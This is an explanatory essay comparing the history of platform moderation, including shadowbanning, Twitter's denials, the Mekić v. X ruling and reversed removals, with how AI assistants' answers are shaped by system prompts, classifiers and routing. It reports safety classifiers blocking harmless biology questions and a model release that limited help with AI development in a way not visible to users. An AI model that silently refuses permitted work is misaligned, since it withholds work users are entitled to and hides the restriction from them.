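# What the history of platform content moderation predicts about trust in AI assistants

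## How platforms and AI assistants shape what people read

Content moderation means deciding whether to remove, demote, label or leave up what a platform's users post. Social media companies make these decisions in enormous numbers, mostly with software, and search companies make similar decisions about web pages. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write their own answers instead of arranging other people's words, but the companies that run them also shape what people read, often in ways those people cannot see. Many users of social media and search came to believe that this hidden shaping favoured a political side. Whether users come to believe the same of assistants depends partly on how companies shape the answers and whom they tell about it.

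### What a platform can do to a post

The most familiar response is removal, where the platform takes down a post or the whole account. Labelling adds a warning or some context to a post that stays up. Leaving a post up is also a decision, at least where someone has reported it or software has flagged it. Demotion is harder to notice. The company keeps the post on the site but shows it to fewer people, or places it lower in a feed or search results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has worked since 2016 under the formula "remove, reduce, inform". In *Taking action*, a short public summary, the company writes that it will often reduce the distribution of content that does not quite meet its standard for removal.

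Platforms demote posts using the same ranking software that fills the feed. That software scores the posts a user might see, largely by how likely the user is to respond, and puts the highest scores first. To find posts to demote, the company trains a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. The classifier picks out material that is misleading, risky or offensive but not bad enough to remove, and the ranking software lowers those posts' scores or leaves them out of recommendations. Followers may still receive them, and anyone who looks for them can find them.

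YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos of certain kinds, including those promoting miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat. Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research traced the practice across several platforms in *Do Not Recommend?* (2022) and found that YouTube had begun it some months before the announcement. The company presented the change as another improvement to its recommendations, and the announcement's title did not indicate that it was moderation. Later that year, YouTube reported a 70% drop in the time US viewers spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly check the figure, because YouTube alone decides which videos count.

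Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that posts attract more interest the closer they come to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. He reasoned that moving the line would only shift that interest to posts near the new one, so Facebook would reduce the distribution of such posts instead of removing them. Gillespie is not convinced by this account of what interests people, and notes that the graphs Zuckerberg published with it look mathematical but are not.

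The four responses differ in what people can see. When the company removes a post, its author can see that it is gone. A label is visible to everybody. When the company demotes a post, the author still sees it in the same place but with fewer views, which could have many ordinary explanations. Readers don't notice the demotion because they have no reason to expect any particular post in their feed. Users call it shadowbanning when a platform demotes or hides their content without telling them.

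Search engines treat web pages in much the same way, omitting some and ranking others lower. A human reviewer at Google who decides that pages break the company's spam policies issues a "manual action". According to Google's *Manual actions report*, most of these lower pages in the results or remove them "without any visual indication to the user". Google notifies the site's owner, who can fix the problem and ask for a review. But spam classifiers handle most enforcement silently, according to PPC Land's *Manual actions*, a trade-press explainer.

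The effect can depend on where the searcher is. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under that policy have, since 30 August, changed results only for people outside the European Economic Area. Inside it, the affected part of the site may instead start to rank separately from the rest of the site. The same search can therefore return different results in Oslo and Toronto because of a reviewer's decision that neither searcher knows about.

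### The path of a question through an AI assistant

A student who asks an AI assistant how scientists got a blood-pressure drug out of snake venom sees only the answer, not what shaped it. In the Taipei Times, Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, listed five layers at which a company can shape an assistant's answers: the training data, the training by feedback, web search, the system prompt and the safety filters. The assistant's memory of the user and the choice of model also shape answers.

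Much of the shaping happens before the student asks a question. The company chooses the model's training text, then fine-tunes the model. Human raters, and increasingly other AI models, score its answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI publishes a long description of the behaviour it wants, the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document a target and admits that its models do not yet fully match it. Training can lag behind the text, teach something nobody intended, or miss an unusual case. The document also covers only the model, not monitoring, memory or other parts of the product. So the student can read what OpenAI was aiming for, but cannot tell from an answer whether an omission reflects that aim, an accident of training or a gap in the model's knowledge.

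The model receives a system prompt along with the user's question. This is a set of instructions from the operator that users do not usually see, and a company can change it without retraining the model. xAI's prompt for Grok is public, so Faddoul can quote its instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. OpenAI announced a change to the default personality of one ChatGPT model in its *Model release notes* in January 2026, but users who do not read those notes would have noticed, at most, a change of tone.

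The model may also draw on details about the student from earlier conversations, and its answer may not show which of them changed it. Some of this memory is used for safety. ChatGPT, for example, uses what OpenAI calls safety summaries to recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. If the assistant searches the web, retrieval software picks the pages that go into the answer. The student can usually open the cited pages but can't see which pages the software passed over. If the software uses a search engine's index, pages that the search engine has demoted are presumably less likely to be used in the answer.

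A safety classifier is a separate model that flags risky requests or answers and triggers a block or some other response. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses captopril, a drug developed from research on snake venom, to show how medical research can resemble dangerous work. Anthropic adds a safety margin, so its classifier also stops requests that are very likely harmless, which leads to false positives (harmless requests wrongly treated as violations). The company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which in its tests cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

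Model routing means sending a message to a different model from the one the user chose or expects, and companies have done it with varying openness. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a visible fallback. A less capable model answers in the same conversation, a notice explains the switch, and a label names the model that replied. Users can turn switching off. Anthropic's classifiers check memory, files and search results as well as the message, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

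OpenAI, by contrast, gave a general warning in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, its head of ChatGPT explained that the switch worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). As of late 2026, older models in business and university accounts could still reroute requests for safety reasons, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

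Most teams show an answer while the output filter is still checking it, because they expect most answers to be fine, according to Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's AI safety staff. When an answer fails the check, users of some OpenAI products see the message "This content can't be shown". They may also see a warning that extra checks are slowing the reply. After a run of risky-looking requests, those checks can apply to everything the account sends for a time. Users can see these messages, just as they can see a refusal, in which the assistant itself says it will not do all or part of what they asked. Faddoul worries about filters that alter an answer before anyone reads it. A demoted post still exists, and its author can compare its reach with that of other posts, but the reader of an altered answer has no original to compare it with.

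### Three levels of openness

A hidden intervention is a change to what a person sees or is told that is not visible to that person when it happens, even if the company has published the general policy. Publishing a policy gives the company a different position to defend than telling nobody would, but in both cases the individual user doesn't know when a change affects them.

Sometimes a company acts without disclosing anything, as YouTube did in the months before January 2019. The public learns of these cases only afterwards, so any list of them is incomplete.

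When a company discloses only a general policy, users know what it does but can't tell when it does it. Facebook publishes a long list of the kinds of content it demotes, but readers can't tell which posts it has demoted. Anthropic took the same approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It disclosed in the model's system card, a technical document that accompanies a release, that it would limit the model's help with some AI development work in a way "not visible to the user", as Fortune (2026) reported.

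A notice tells a person that the company has made a decision about their post or request. Google's messages to site owners are notices, and so are Anthropic's fallback labels. Notices vary in detail. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* describes how, after a 2021 case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the company began telling users in more detail when it had restricted their content because a government had reported it as illegal. A notice that also names the rule and the facts behind the decision is a statement of reasons.

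Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to describe their moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic ones, in their terms and conditions. Article 17 requires hosting services to send the person who posted a statement of reasons when they restrict a post as illegal or against their terms, including by removing or demoting it. Readers get only a general account of the main criteria the platform uses to rank what they see.

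A platform's decision can be visible to one person and hidden from another. When a search engine takes manual action against a site, for example, the site owner can see it but the searcher can't. With an assistant, the same person usually fills both roles, because the user makes the request that the company restricts and also reads the result. If the user gets no notice, there is normally no site owner or author who might get one instead and alert others.

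### Why companies keep quiet

The usual defence of secrecy is that people who want to beat a rule will study it. Google points out that some people have tried to trick their way to the top of search results for as long as search engines have existed. The Forum AI essay recalls that social media users responded to early filters by misspelling slurs, putting text inside images and changing their code words from week to week. Moderators turned to signals that are harder to fake, such as how fast and in what pattern a post spreads. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument in Article 17, which exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, in effect spam, from the statement of reasons requirement. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic defended Fable 5's invisible limits with a related argument, that people can probe safeguards they can see, but later apologised and made the limits visible.

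Delaying a search penalty also leaves readers with bad results for longer. When someone asked Google to warn site owners first, its search advocate John Mueller replied that it would be strange to leave bad results up for a week on purpose, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

Explaining each moderation decision accurately and paying people to hear appeals costs more than having software send a form message. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam in the first three months of 2025 and on a billion fake accounts. At that volume, even a small share of appeals would keep a large staff busy.

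These are real reasons, but companies sometimes use them to justify too much secrecy. They support hiding how a company detects abuse, but do much less to support hiding from an ordinary user that a decision was made. Google tells site owners about manual actions, including some against spammers, and still fights spam. Anthropic shows its fallbacks and instead discourages probing by charging for certain requests that its classifiers stop before the model produces any output. Gillespie also offers a less flattering explanation, which is that platforms fear that people who look closely at demotion will call them biased for intervening or unaccountable for hiding it, so they benefit when public debate stays focused on removal.

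### Trust, reliance and legitimacy

Trust in a service is the belief that it is accurate and fair, while reliance is using it. A person can think a search engine is slanted and still use it twenty times a day because the alternatives are worse or the habit is strong, so usage figures are weak evidence of trust. A decision has legitimacy when people accept that it was rightly made even though they dislike it, as a losing team may accept a referee's call. A company that removes a post is unlikely to please the person who wrote it, but that person may still accept the decision as legitimate.

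The argument that AI assistants will repeat the platforms' history is based on a sequence of events. A company does something without telling users, and someone discovers it through a leak, a test or a close reading of a technical document. The company then explains or denies it. Users decide whether the cause was politics, money, caution or error, and they trust the service less if they believe the motive was bad.

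Hidden moderation doesn't always lead to distrust. Users may never discover it, or a good explanation may satisfy them. Distrust can also arise without hidden moderation, since a user whose view counts fall for ordinary reasons may wrongly conclude that the platform demoted their posts. Distrust can also come first. Someone who already thinks a company is hostile to their side will readily read a political motive into a spam filter's mistake. A survey that finds distrust and a belief in hidden moderation in the same people therefore cannot show, on its own, which came first.

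## Shadowbanning: reduced reach without notice

Shadowbanning began as a way to deal with people who evaded open bans, since a banned spammer can open a new account within minutes. Some bulletin-board software of the mid-1980s already had a "twit bit", a setting that let troublesome users keep reading but hid their posts from everyone else. The name "shadow ban" probably comes from moderators at the website Something Awful, who tried the feature briefly in 2001. A shadow-banned user could log in, post, and see the post in the thread as usual, but nobody else could see it. Michael Pryor, whose company Fog Creek built a version into its own software, explained in 2006 that trolls can't keep an argument going if nobody answers them, and that spammers who came back to check would find their spam still in place.

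*The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) describes the outcome of a shadowban as almost totally non-transparent, unlike that of a suspension, which the user at least notices. Mistakes were therefore hard to correct. One Reddit user was shadowbanned by accident, posted for a year without anyone seeing the comments, and got them restored only after contacting support.

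Forum operators expected ignored users to lose interest and leave. Large platforms usually hide content less completely, and there is little evidence that this changes users' behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) bases its conclusion on two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network. It also discusses an earlier Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that users were less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one and told them, while silent filtering had no significant effect. Demotion may still spare readers unpleasant content, but users can't learn from a demotion they don't know about.

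### How the word widened

As platforms began demoting posts, users extended the term "shadowbanning" to cover this practice. In this newer sense, a shadowbanned account's posts stay up, but other users are less likely to see them. Gillespie finds "shadowbanning" and "suppression" more compelling names for this than "borderline content" policy, the phrase YouTube and Facebook prefer.

The companies mostly kept to the older sense of the term. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that shadowbanning was "not a thing" on Instagram. In a December 2022 column that Prasashan republished, the writer judged that Mosseri meant the older sense. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, by Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, describes a patent that Instagram's parent company, Facebook (now Meta), filed for in 2011 and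 received in 2015. The patent covers the older technique of showing a blocked comment to its author so that the author does not notice the block. A Meta spokesperson told Nicholas that the company's patents don't necessarily cover technology in its products.

### Twitter's denial

In July 2018, Gizmodo noticed that Twitter had changed its search box without announcing it. Some accounts no longer appeared as suggestions when a user began typing their names, though searching for the full name still found them. On 25 July, Vice News reported that the affected accounts included prominent Republicans, such as the chair of the party's national committee, and called it shadow banning. Donald Trump repeated the charge the next day and called the practice "discriminatory and illegal". In *Twitter Responds to Claims of 'Shadow Banning'*, Gizmodo blamed Vice for turning a small change, aimed at known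 bad-faith accounts, into a purely partisan story.

Twitter answered that evening in a blog post by two executives, Vijaya Gadde and Kayvon Beykpour, which *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018) reproduces. "We do not shadow ban," they wrote. They defined the practice as deliberately making content "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge. By this definition Twitter was not shadow banning, because anyone could still visit the profiles. Gadde and Beykpour said that Twitter ranked tweets and search results using many signals, and that users could always see tweets from accounts they followed, "although you may have to do more work to find them". They separately denied shadow banning on the basis of political views.

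The company said the fault had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts worldwide and not just one political side, according to Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018). The Daily Caller, as quoted by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, reported that the executives conceded Twitter's algorithm had limited the congressmen's visibility because accounts that Twitter was trying to suppress had engaged with theirs. Beykpour said the company had fixed the problem, and PolitiFact summed up its check of Trump's claim as "Twitter fixed a glitch".

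Conservative critics thought the post conceded their point. Hot Air's *Twitter: Of course we don't shadow ban (okay, maybe a little)* (2018) interpreted it as denying the extreme practice while admitting to a milder one. Critics could also point to reports that similarly prominent Democrats had not faced the same problem.

Both sides may have been partly right. Software that rates an account by who interacts with it can reduce one party's reach more than the other's without using any information about politics, if the accounts it rates as untrustworthy interact more with that party's politicians. Twitter's figure could not resolve the dispute because it was a worldwide total, in the hundreds of thousands, that didn't show how the accounts were divided between parties.

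In December 2019 a Twitter spokesperson told a reporter that the company's position on shadowbanning had not changed and "we don't do it", according to The Daily Dot's *Report says shadowbanning is real—and it's suppressing sex workers*. In 2020 hackers got into Twitter's internal tools, and leaked screenshots showed account flags reading "Trends Blacklisted" and "Search Blacklisted". Twitter took down tweets containing the screenshots, saying the images exposed sensitive user information, and some users accused it of a cover-up.

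Fuller evidence came after Elon Musk bought the company and gave internal documents to journalists, who published them in threads known as the Twitter Files. The second thread, on 8 December 2022, described what previous management called "visibility filtering". Staff could tag an account "Do not amplify" or put it on blacklists that made it less prominent in trending topics and search results. The page for one conservative account, Libs of TikTok, carried a warning that only a group of mostly senior officials should make decisions about it. Musk presented the material as proof that Twitter had penalised conservatives.

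The documents establish that Twitter had tools for limiting specific accounts and used them while its spokespeople denied shadowbanning. They are much weaker evidence of political bias, because the journalists published examples, which cannot show how often staff used the same tools on left-wing accounts or apolitical spammers. The documents also do not contradict the 2018 denial as worded, since a blacklisted account's tweets remained on its profile.

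### How users tried to find out

The Twitter Files named a few accounts, but everyone else had to infer from clues whether their reach had been reduced. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) surveyed US social media users for Nicholas's 2022 report, *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning*, and 9.2% believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The share was 8.1% among Facebook users and 4.1% among Twitter users. CDT's questionnaire, *Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), counted people who only "had a feeling" as well as those who said they knew. It also set a quota of 300 people who believed they had been shadowbanned, which probably explains why Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* reports 274 of them among 1,205 respondents, a much higher proportion than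 9.2%.

Among users who believed they had been shadowbanned, 39% attributed it to their political views and 29% to their position on social issues, according to *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* by Dhanaraj Thakur, CDT's research director. These users were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. The figures measure only what users believed.

A drop in likes, comments and shares most often first made them suspicious, and 44% mentioned it. Another 42% had looked for their posts from a second account and not found them. Checking from a second account is the better test, but mainly for search. Something is wrong if a search for the exact name doesn't return the account, but a post missing from the second account's feed proves little because the platform fills each feed differently. Neither test can show whether the cause is a penalty or a malfunction.

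Researchers call the explanations that users put together from such clues folk theories. *The shadow banning controversy* (Savolainen, 2022) uses the term "algorithmic folklore" for beliefs about moderation that users pass on informally and that may conflict with the official account. Some of these beliefs were correct. In 2019, after pole dancers on Instagram compared notes and protested, the company apologized for wrongly demoting their hashtags. But a user acting alone couldn't easily test whether they had been shadowbanned, because they could take a recovery in reach as the end of a ban and continued low reach as a sign that the ban was still on. A denial from the company didn't help, because the user couldn't tell which meaning of "shadowban" the company was denying.

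### What outside measurements found

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, ran the search test on a large scale, checking more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three restrictions: absence from search suggestions, absence from search results, and replies hidden within conversations. Roughly one profile in 40 had a restriction. Twitter had sometimes blamed bugs for such cases. Bugs that struck at random should leave the affected accounts scattered across the network, but the researchers found them clustered among users who interacted with one another. They concluded that the bug explanation was statistically unlikely.

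That conclusion holds only for a bug that affects every account with the same probability. A faulty rule that lowers accounts' rankings because of the accounts they are connected to would also produce clusters. Twitter described something close to this in 2018. The study makes a random malfunction implausible, but it cannot distinguish a deliberate policy from a systematic error.

In *Silenced on social media* (2023), Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly tested about 25,000 US Twitter accounts during 2020 and 2021. Shadowbans were relatively rare, more likely for accounts that behaved like bots and less likely for verified ones. In a short earlier paper, *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), the same team found little evidence that right-wing accounts were more likely to be shadowbanned, after controlling for incivility, bot-like behaviour and network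 size. This is the best evidence against the claim that Twitter's software singled out conservatives for their views. But if right-wing accounts were more often uncivil by the study's measure, they could have received more bans overall and still show no difference after the adjustment. Conservatives who saw many of their allies banned might therefore have been right that their side was banned more often.

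Both teams tested search and replies, where outsiders can detect a restriction. Demotion in the feed is harder to detect. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) used the view counts that Twitter began to show in 2022 to study more than 40 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. The researchers scored each tweet's views relative to its author's popularity. Tweets with links to outside websites had a median score about eight times lower in the Ukraine data and four times lower in the election data, regardless of the link's politics or reliability. The researchers found no systematic penalty for particular communities or viewpoints, but individual accounts differed widely. Donald Trump's median score was about four times Kamala Harris's. Without access to the algorithm, the researchers could not determine how much of this the platform caused.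 The tweets all date from around or after Musk's takeover, so the study also can't test his allegations about the previous management.

Such data can easily mislead. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated each hourly reading as a separate observation, the odds against the gap in reach between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos being due to chance appeared to be more than 10 to the power of 140. But readings of the same video an hour apart are nearly identical. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. They then randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts so that there could be no real effect. The hourly method still reported a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the account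 method.

Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that they found no moderate-to-large suppression, which slightly overstates what their data show. With only 31 accounts on the Trump topic, their margin of error does not rule out a pro-Trump account getting more views per follower than an anti-Trump one in about three of every four random pairings. The result is a strong warning about method but weaker evidence about TikTok. Creators who compare view counts and campaigners who add up hashtag totals make the same kind of comparison with less data and fewer checks.

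### Mekić v. X

In one case a user got the platform to confirm a restriction. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, had some 20,000 followers and a paid account on X (formerly Twitter). On 11 October 2023 he posted about criticism of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. Two days later other users told him they couldn't find his account. He wrote to X at once and received a stock reply saying that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". In January 2024, after he had gone to court, X's lawyers explained that the post had triggered a temporary restriction on his whole account. An automated system for finding child sexual abuse material had flagged the post, but X had since decided that the post broke no rule.

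During the restriction, X did not suggest Mekić's account to people who began typing its name, show his posts in search results, or put them in the timelines of people who did not follow him. X argued that he could still use the service's main functions and that its terms allowed it to change or withdraw features for any reason. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected both arguments on 5 July 2024. It held that X had breached its contract with Mekić and that terms giving the company unlimited discretion were unfair to a consumer.

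The court also held that Article 17 of the DSA required X to give reasons for the restriction, and that none of X's messages met this requirement. X argued that it could not explain every decision at its scale. The judge replied that X had offered nothing to support this, and that the DSA requires more of large platforms.

The judge found in the judgment's reasoning that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA, but refused to issue a formal declaration because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from X's silence. Some summaries overstate this result, including *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024), which reports that the court declared a violation. The court ordered X to pay Mekić $1.87, the share of his subscription covering the restricted days, and his costs of €162.43, and to provide a proper contact point, with a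 penalty of €100 a day for delay.

Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that Mekić could prove his case because missing search results are easy to demonstrate. A user whose posts merely rank lower in recommendations has no comparable test and would struggle to meet the burden of proof.

### Denial compared with the demotion itself

People who believed that a platform had demoted them often resented its denials as well. Thakur reports that people in CDT's research felt persecuted by the companies and "gaslit" by their public statements, which made them doubt what they had seen themselves. Cotter, who interviewed 17 Instagram influencers for *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls this "black box gaslighting". Because only the platform knows how its algorithm works, people assume that what it says about the algorithm is right, and the company can use that assumption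 to discredit critics whose observations are sound. Cotter adds that the platform's own account is also partial.

Instagram's earlier denials looked worse when it later began to show users whether their posts were eligible for recommendation. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people who post pole-dancing videos. Most were glad at least to know, but 65% said the notices had not improved their experience, and one wrote that learning that "all of our hypotheses were correct" made it worse. Because Are recruited them mainly through her own Instagram account, they are probably angrier than most users. Interviews and surveys of this kind also can't establish how much of the anger comes from the denial and how much from the lost audience.

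Twitter's 2018 post suggests that a narrow denial can make readers doubt a company's other claims. In it, the company claimed that it did not shadow ban, and that it did not do so for political reasons. The first claim was true only under a definition that most users no longer had in mind. A later audit by Jaidka and colleagues gives the second some support, but a reader who saw that the first was misleading had little reason to believe the second. The executives could have opened with what they wrote further down, that Twitter ranked some accounts lower because of how they and the accounts around them behaved. Since the post already included this explanation, moving it to the top would not have given spammers any new information.

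X lifted the restriction on Mekić within days. He had also sued under EU data protection law to learn how X had reached its decision. According to Pinsent Masons, the court in that case ordered X to disclose information including the "reputation scores" it kept on him, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X supplied some of the information in August 2024. Universiteit Leiden (2025) reported that the two sides were back in court in March 2025.

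## Removals that were later reversed

Platforms often tell people when they remove a post, so people argue more about why the company removed it than about whether it did. A decision that was reasonable given the facts moderators had that day can look dishonest later, when the facts turn out differently or the company drops the rule, because everyone now knows the outcome but few people know what information the moderators had. If the company gave no reasons at the time, it has only its own word that it made an honest mistake, and people who already suspected a political motive have little reason to accept that.

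An early dispute of this kind concerned Trending Topics, Facebook's list of popular news subjects beside the feed. In May 2016 Gizmodo reported that contract journalists chose the subjects, and that one former member of the team accused colleagues of leaving out stories popular with conservatives. Others on the team denied it, and Facebook's own inquiry found no systematic bias. Choosing stories is routine at newspapers, but Facebook had not told users that its list had editors. Facebook dismissed the team that August and left more of the work to software, which within days promoted a false story about a Fox News presenter.

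### The New York Post story

The 2016 US presidential election helps explain Twitter's decision in October 2020. Russian military intelligence stole documents and leaked them during the 2016 campaign, and Congress later criticised the platforms for doing too little. Twitter responded with a rule against distributing hacked material. Federal agencies warned the company throughout 2020 to expect another such leak, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021), which draws on a declaration by Yoel Roth, then head of Twitter's site integrity team. Roth wrote that he also learned of rumours in meetings with the agencies that a leak would involve Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. The commission described this as an official warning, but the passage it quotes from Roth does not identify who passed on the rumour.

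On 14 October the New York Post published emails that it said came from Hunter Biden's laptop. The emails suggested that he had used his father's position to help his business in Ukraine. That morning Roth wrote to colleagues that the story "isn't clearly violative of our hacked materials policy", according to a message that a congressman read out at a 2023 hearing and the House Oversight Committee later published. Roth said he did not specifically remember the message. Twitter's safety leadership nevertheless applied the hacked-materials policy. It also applied a rule against posting private information, because the emails showed addresses and phone numbers.

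Twitter stopped users from posting links to the story, even in private messages, and sent people who clicked an existing link to a page calling it "unsafe", The Washington Times (2020) reported. It also locked the accounts of people who had shared the story until they deleted their tweets. Users could still discuss what the emails said. Engadget noted that Twitter only "eventually" cited its policy on hacked materials. Facebook took the less drastic step of sending the story to fact-checkers and demoting it while it waited for their answer.

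Twitter reversed its decision in stages. On 15 October its policy chief, Vijaya Gadde, announced that the company would remove hacked material only when hackers or their associates posted it, and would label other tweets instead (Wagner, 2020, *Twitter pulls back on key policy after N.Y. Post firestorm*). A spokesman said Twitter would still block the Post's story, according to Bloomberg's *Twitter Revises Hacked Documents Policy After N.Y. Post Dispute*. By the next day Twitter had stopped blocking it, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had written that "straight blocking of URLs was wrong". The Post had refused to delete its tweets and did not get its account back until 30 October, four days before the election, according to DW's *Twitter backs down in NY Post Hunter Biden row* (2020).

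Roth told Congress that the block was a mistake that came from wanting not to repeat 2016 (*Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, Roth, 2023). He had advised leaving the links up but keeping Twitter's algorithms from recommending them. This would have restricted readers less but been harder for them to notice. The written rule did not provide for that option, and the company chose to follow the rule strictly. Facebook did demote the story, a response close to what Roth had advised, and got much the same criticism. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that the reporting had turned out not to be Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. He added that the company no longer demotes posts in the US while waiting for fact-checkers.

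The former Twitter executives who testified in 2023 conceded the mistake but denied that Democrats or law enforcement had pressured them (Fortune, 2023). The election commission had already accepted that Twitter acted for commercial reasons. *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, by two Republican commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, confirms that the vote was unanimous. But the commission was deciding whether the block was an illegal campaign contribution, and it relied heavily on Twitter's own account.

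Critics focus more on the FBI. The House Judiciary Committee (2024), then under Republican control, argued that the bureau had spent months leading the companies to believe that such allegations were Russian work. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019, which makes its general warnings look worse. The committee's evidence about the effect on the election is poor. The committee cites a poll by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, in which 45.1% of Biden voters said they had been unaware of the allegations. The group calculated that 9.4% of Biden's voters would not have voted for him if they had all known. People miss news stories for many reasons, and asking them afterwards how they would have voted cannot isolate the effect of blocking links for two days.

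### The ban on calling Covid-19 man-made

Facebook began demoting what it called "conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus" in 2020, according to the Supreme Court (2024), which heard a case about the government's role in such decisions. On 8 February 2021, Facebook started removing some of them. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, announced the change in an update to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). He said that Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies and was adding several "debunked claims" to the list it removed, including the claims that "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" and that vaccines cause autism. Enforcement began immediately, and Facebook could remove groups or accounts that kept repeating the claims.

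Expert opinion at the time favoured a natural origin, and the next day a WHO team in Wuhan called a laboratory leak extremely unlikely. But "debunked" overstated what was known, because nobody had found the animal that passed the virus to people or ruled out an accident. The rule was also narrower than many people thought. It covered claims that the virus was man-made, and a laboratory can leak a virus that it collected from bats and never altered. News reports blurred this difference. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described the rule as a ban on suggesting that the virus emerged from a laboratory. Outsiders could not easily check whether Facebook's moderators applied the distinction more carefully.

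The ban lasted 107 days. On 26 May Rosen wrote that Facebook would stop removing the claim "in light of ongoing investigations" and after consulting public health experts. Earlier that month a group of prominent scientists had called for a proper investigation of both theories, and Reuters reported that the change came as President Biden ordered his aides to look into the virus's origin. Scientists and officials had become more willing to treat the question as open, although the evidence about the virus had changed much less.

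The origin of COVID-19 is still an open question. Justice Samuel Alito (2024), in *Murthy v. Missouri*, wrote that the FBI and the Department of Energy had found the laboratory theory "probably correct". He left out that the department had low confidence in its view and that other US agencies leaned towards a natural origin. Both bodies were also referring to a laboratory leak, not a man-made virus. Facebook therefore declared an open question settled and later had to take that back, but the claim it banned has not been proved true.

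### Confident wording and missing corrections

Facebook could have removed the same posts with less risk to its reputation. If Rosen had written that health agencies considered the claim unlikely and that Facebook would remove it for the time being, the company could have ended the rule in May without contradicting itself. Twitter had a similar problem when it called links "unsafe", which normally warns of viruses or password theft. Twitter feared that a foreign government might be using a newspaper to influence an election. Readers could have judged that suspicion for themselves if Twitter had told them about it. Dorsey himself called blocking the links without context "unacceptable".

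Neither company did much for the people it had restricted. Since December 2020, Facebook had been notifying people who had liked or commented on certain dangerous Covid misinformation that it later removed, with a picture of the post and an explanation of why it was false. Rosen announced nothing similar in May 2021. His two-sentence update did not withdraw the word "debunked" or mention restoring posts or lifting penalties on accounts that had repeated the claim. Twitter restored the Post's access to its account two weeks after it unblocked the links.

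The reasons for both decisions came out slowly and mostly from sources other than Twitter. The public learned of Roth's objection and the rumours about Hunter Biden from legal filings, leaks and hearings, so each new detail looked like something Twitter had hidden. If Twitter had published a short note on the day stating the rule, the warnings and the doubts, the same details would have been part of its explanation. It might have had good reason to withhold some of them, since agencies expect discretion about intelligence warnings and admitting doubt invites pressure to give way, but those reasons weaken after an election. Roth told Congress that when companies are not transparent, "people reasonably assume that there's opportunity for abuse".

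### Government contact that users learned of later

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a company to change what speech it carries. In 2021, White House officials said at press conferences that they wanted platforms to act against Covid misinformation. Their written messages to the companies became public later, through a lawsuit that Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals brought in 2022 and through documents that the House Judiciary Committee obtained.

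The harshest messages went to Facebook. In March 2021 Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, emailed the company under the subject line "You are hiding the ball". His colleague Andy Slavitt added that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Facebook promised to remove groups and accounts that disproportionately promoted sensational material about vaccine risks, while acknowledging that users' stories about their own experiences were often true. In April it told the White House that a Tucker Carlson video about one vaccine did not qualify for removal, so it would demote the video instead. Flaherty was not satisfied and told the company that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection".

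Alito called this coercion. He argued that Facebook could not safely ignore the White House. He said the company depends on a law that shields it from liability for users' posts, fears antitrust suits and needs American diplomats to defend it abroad. In May 2021, the White House press secretary had called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned the president's support for a "robust anti-trust program".

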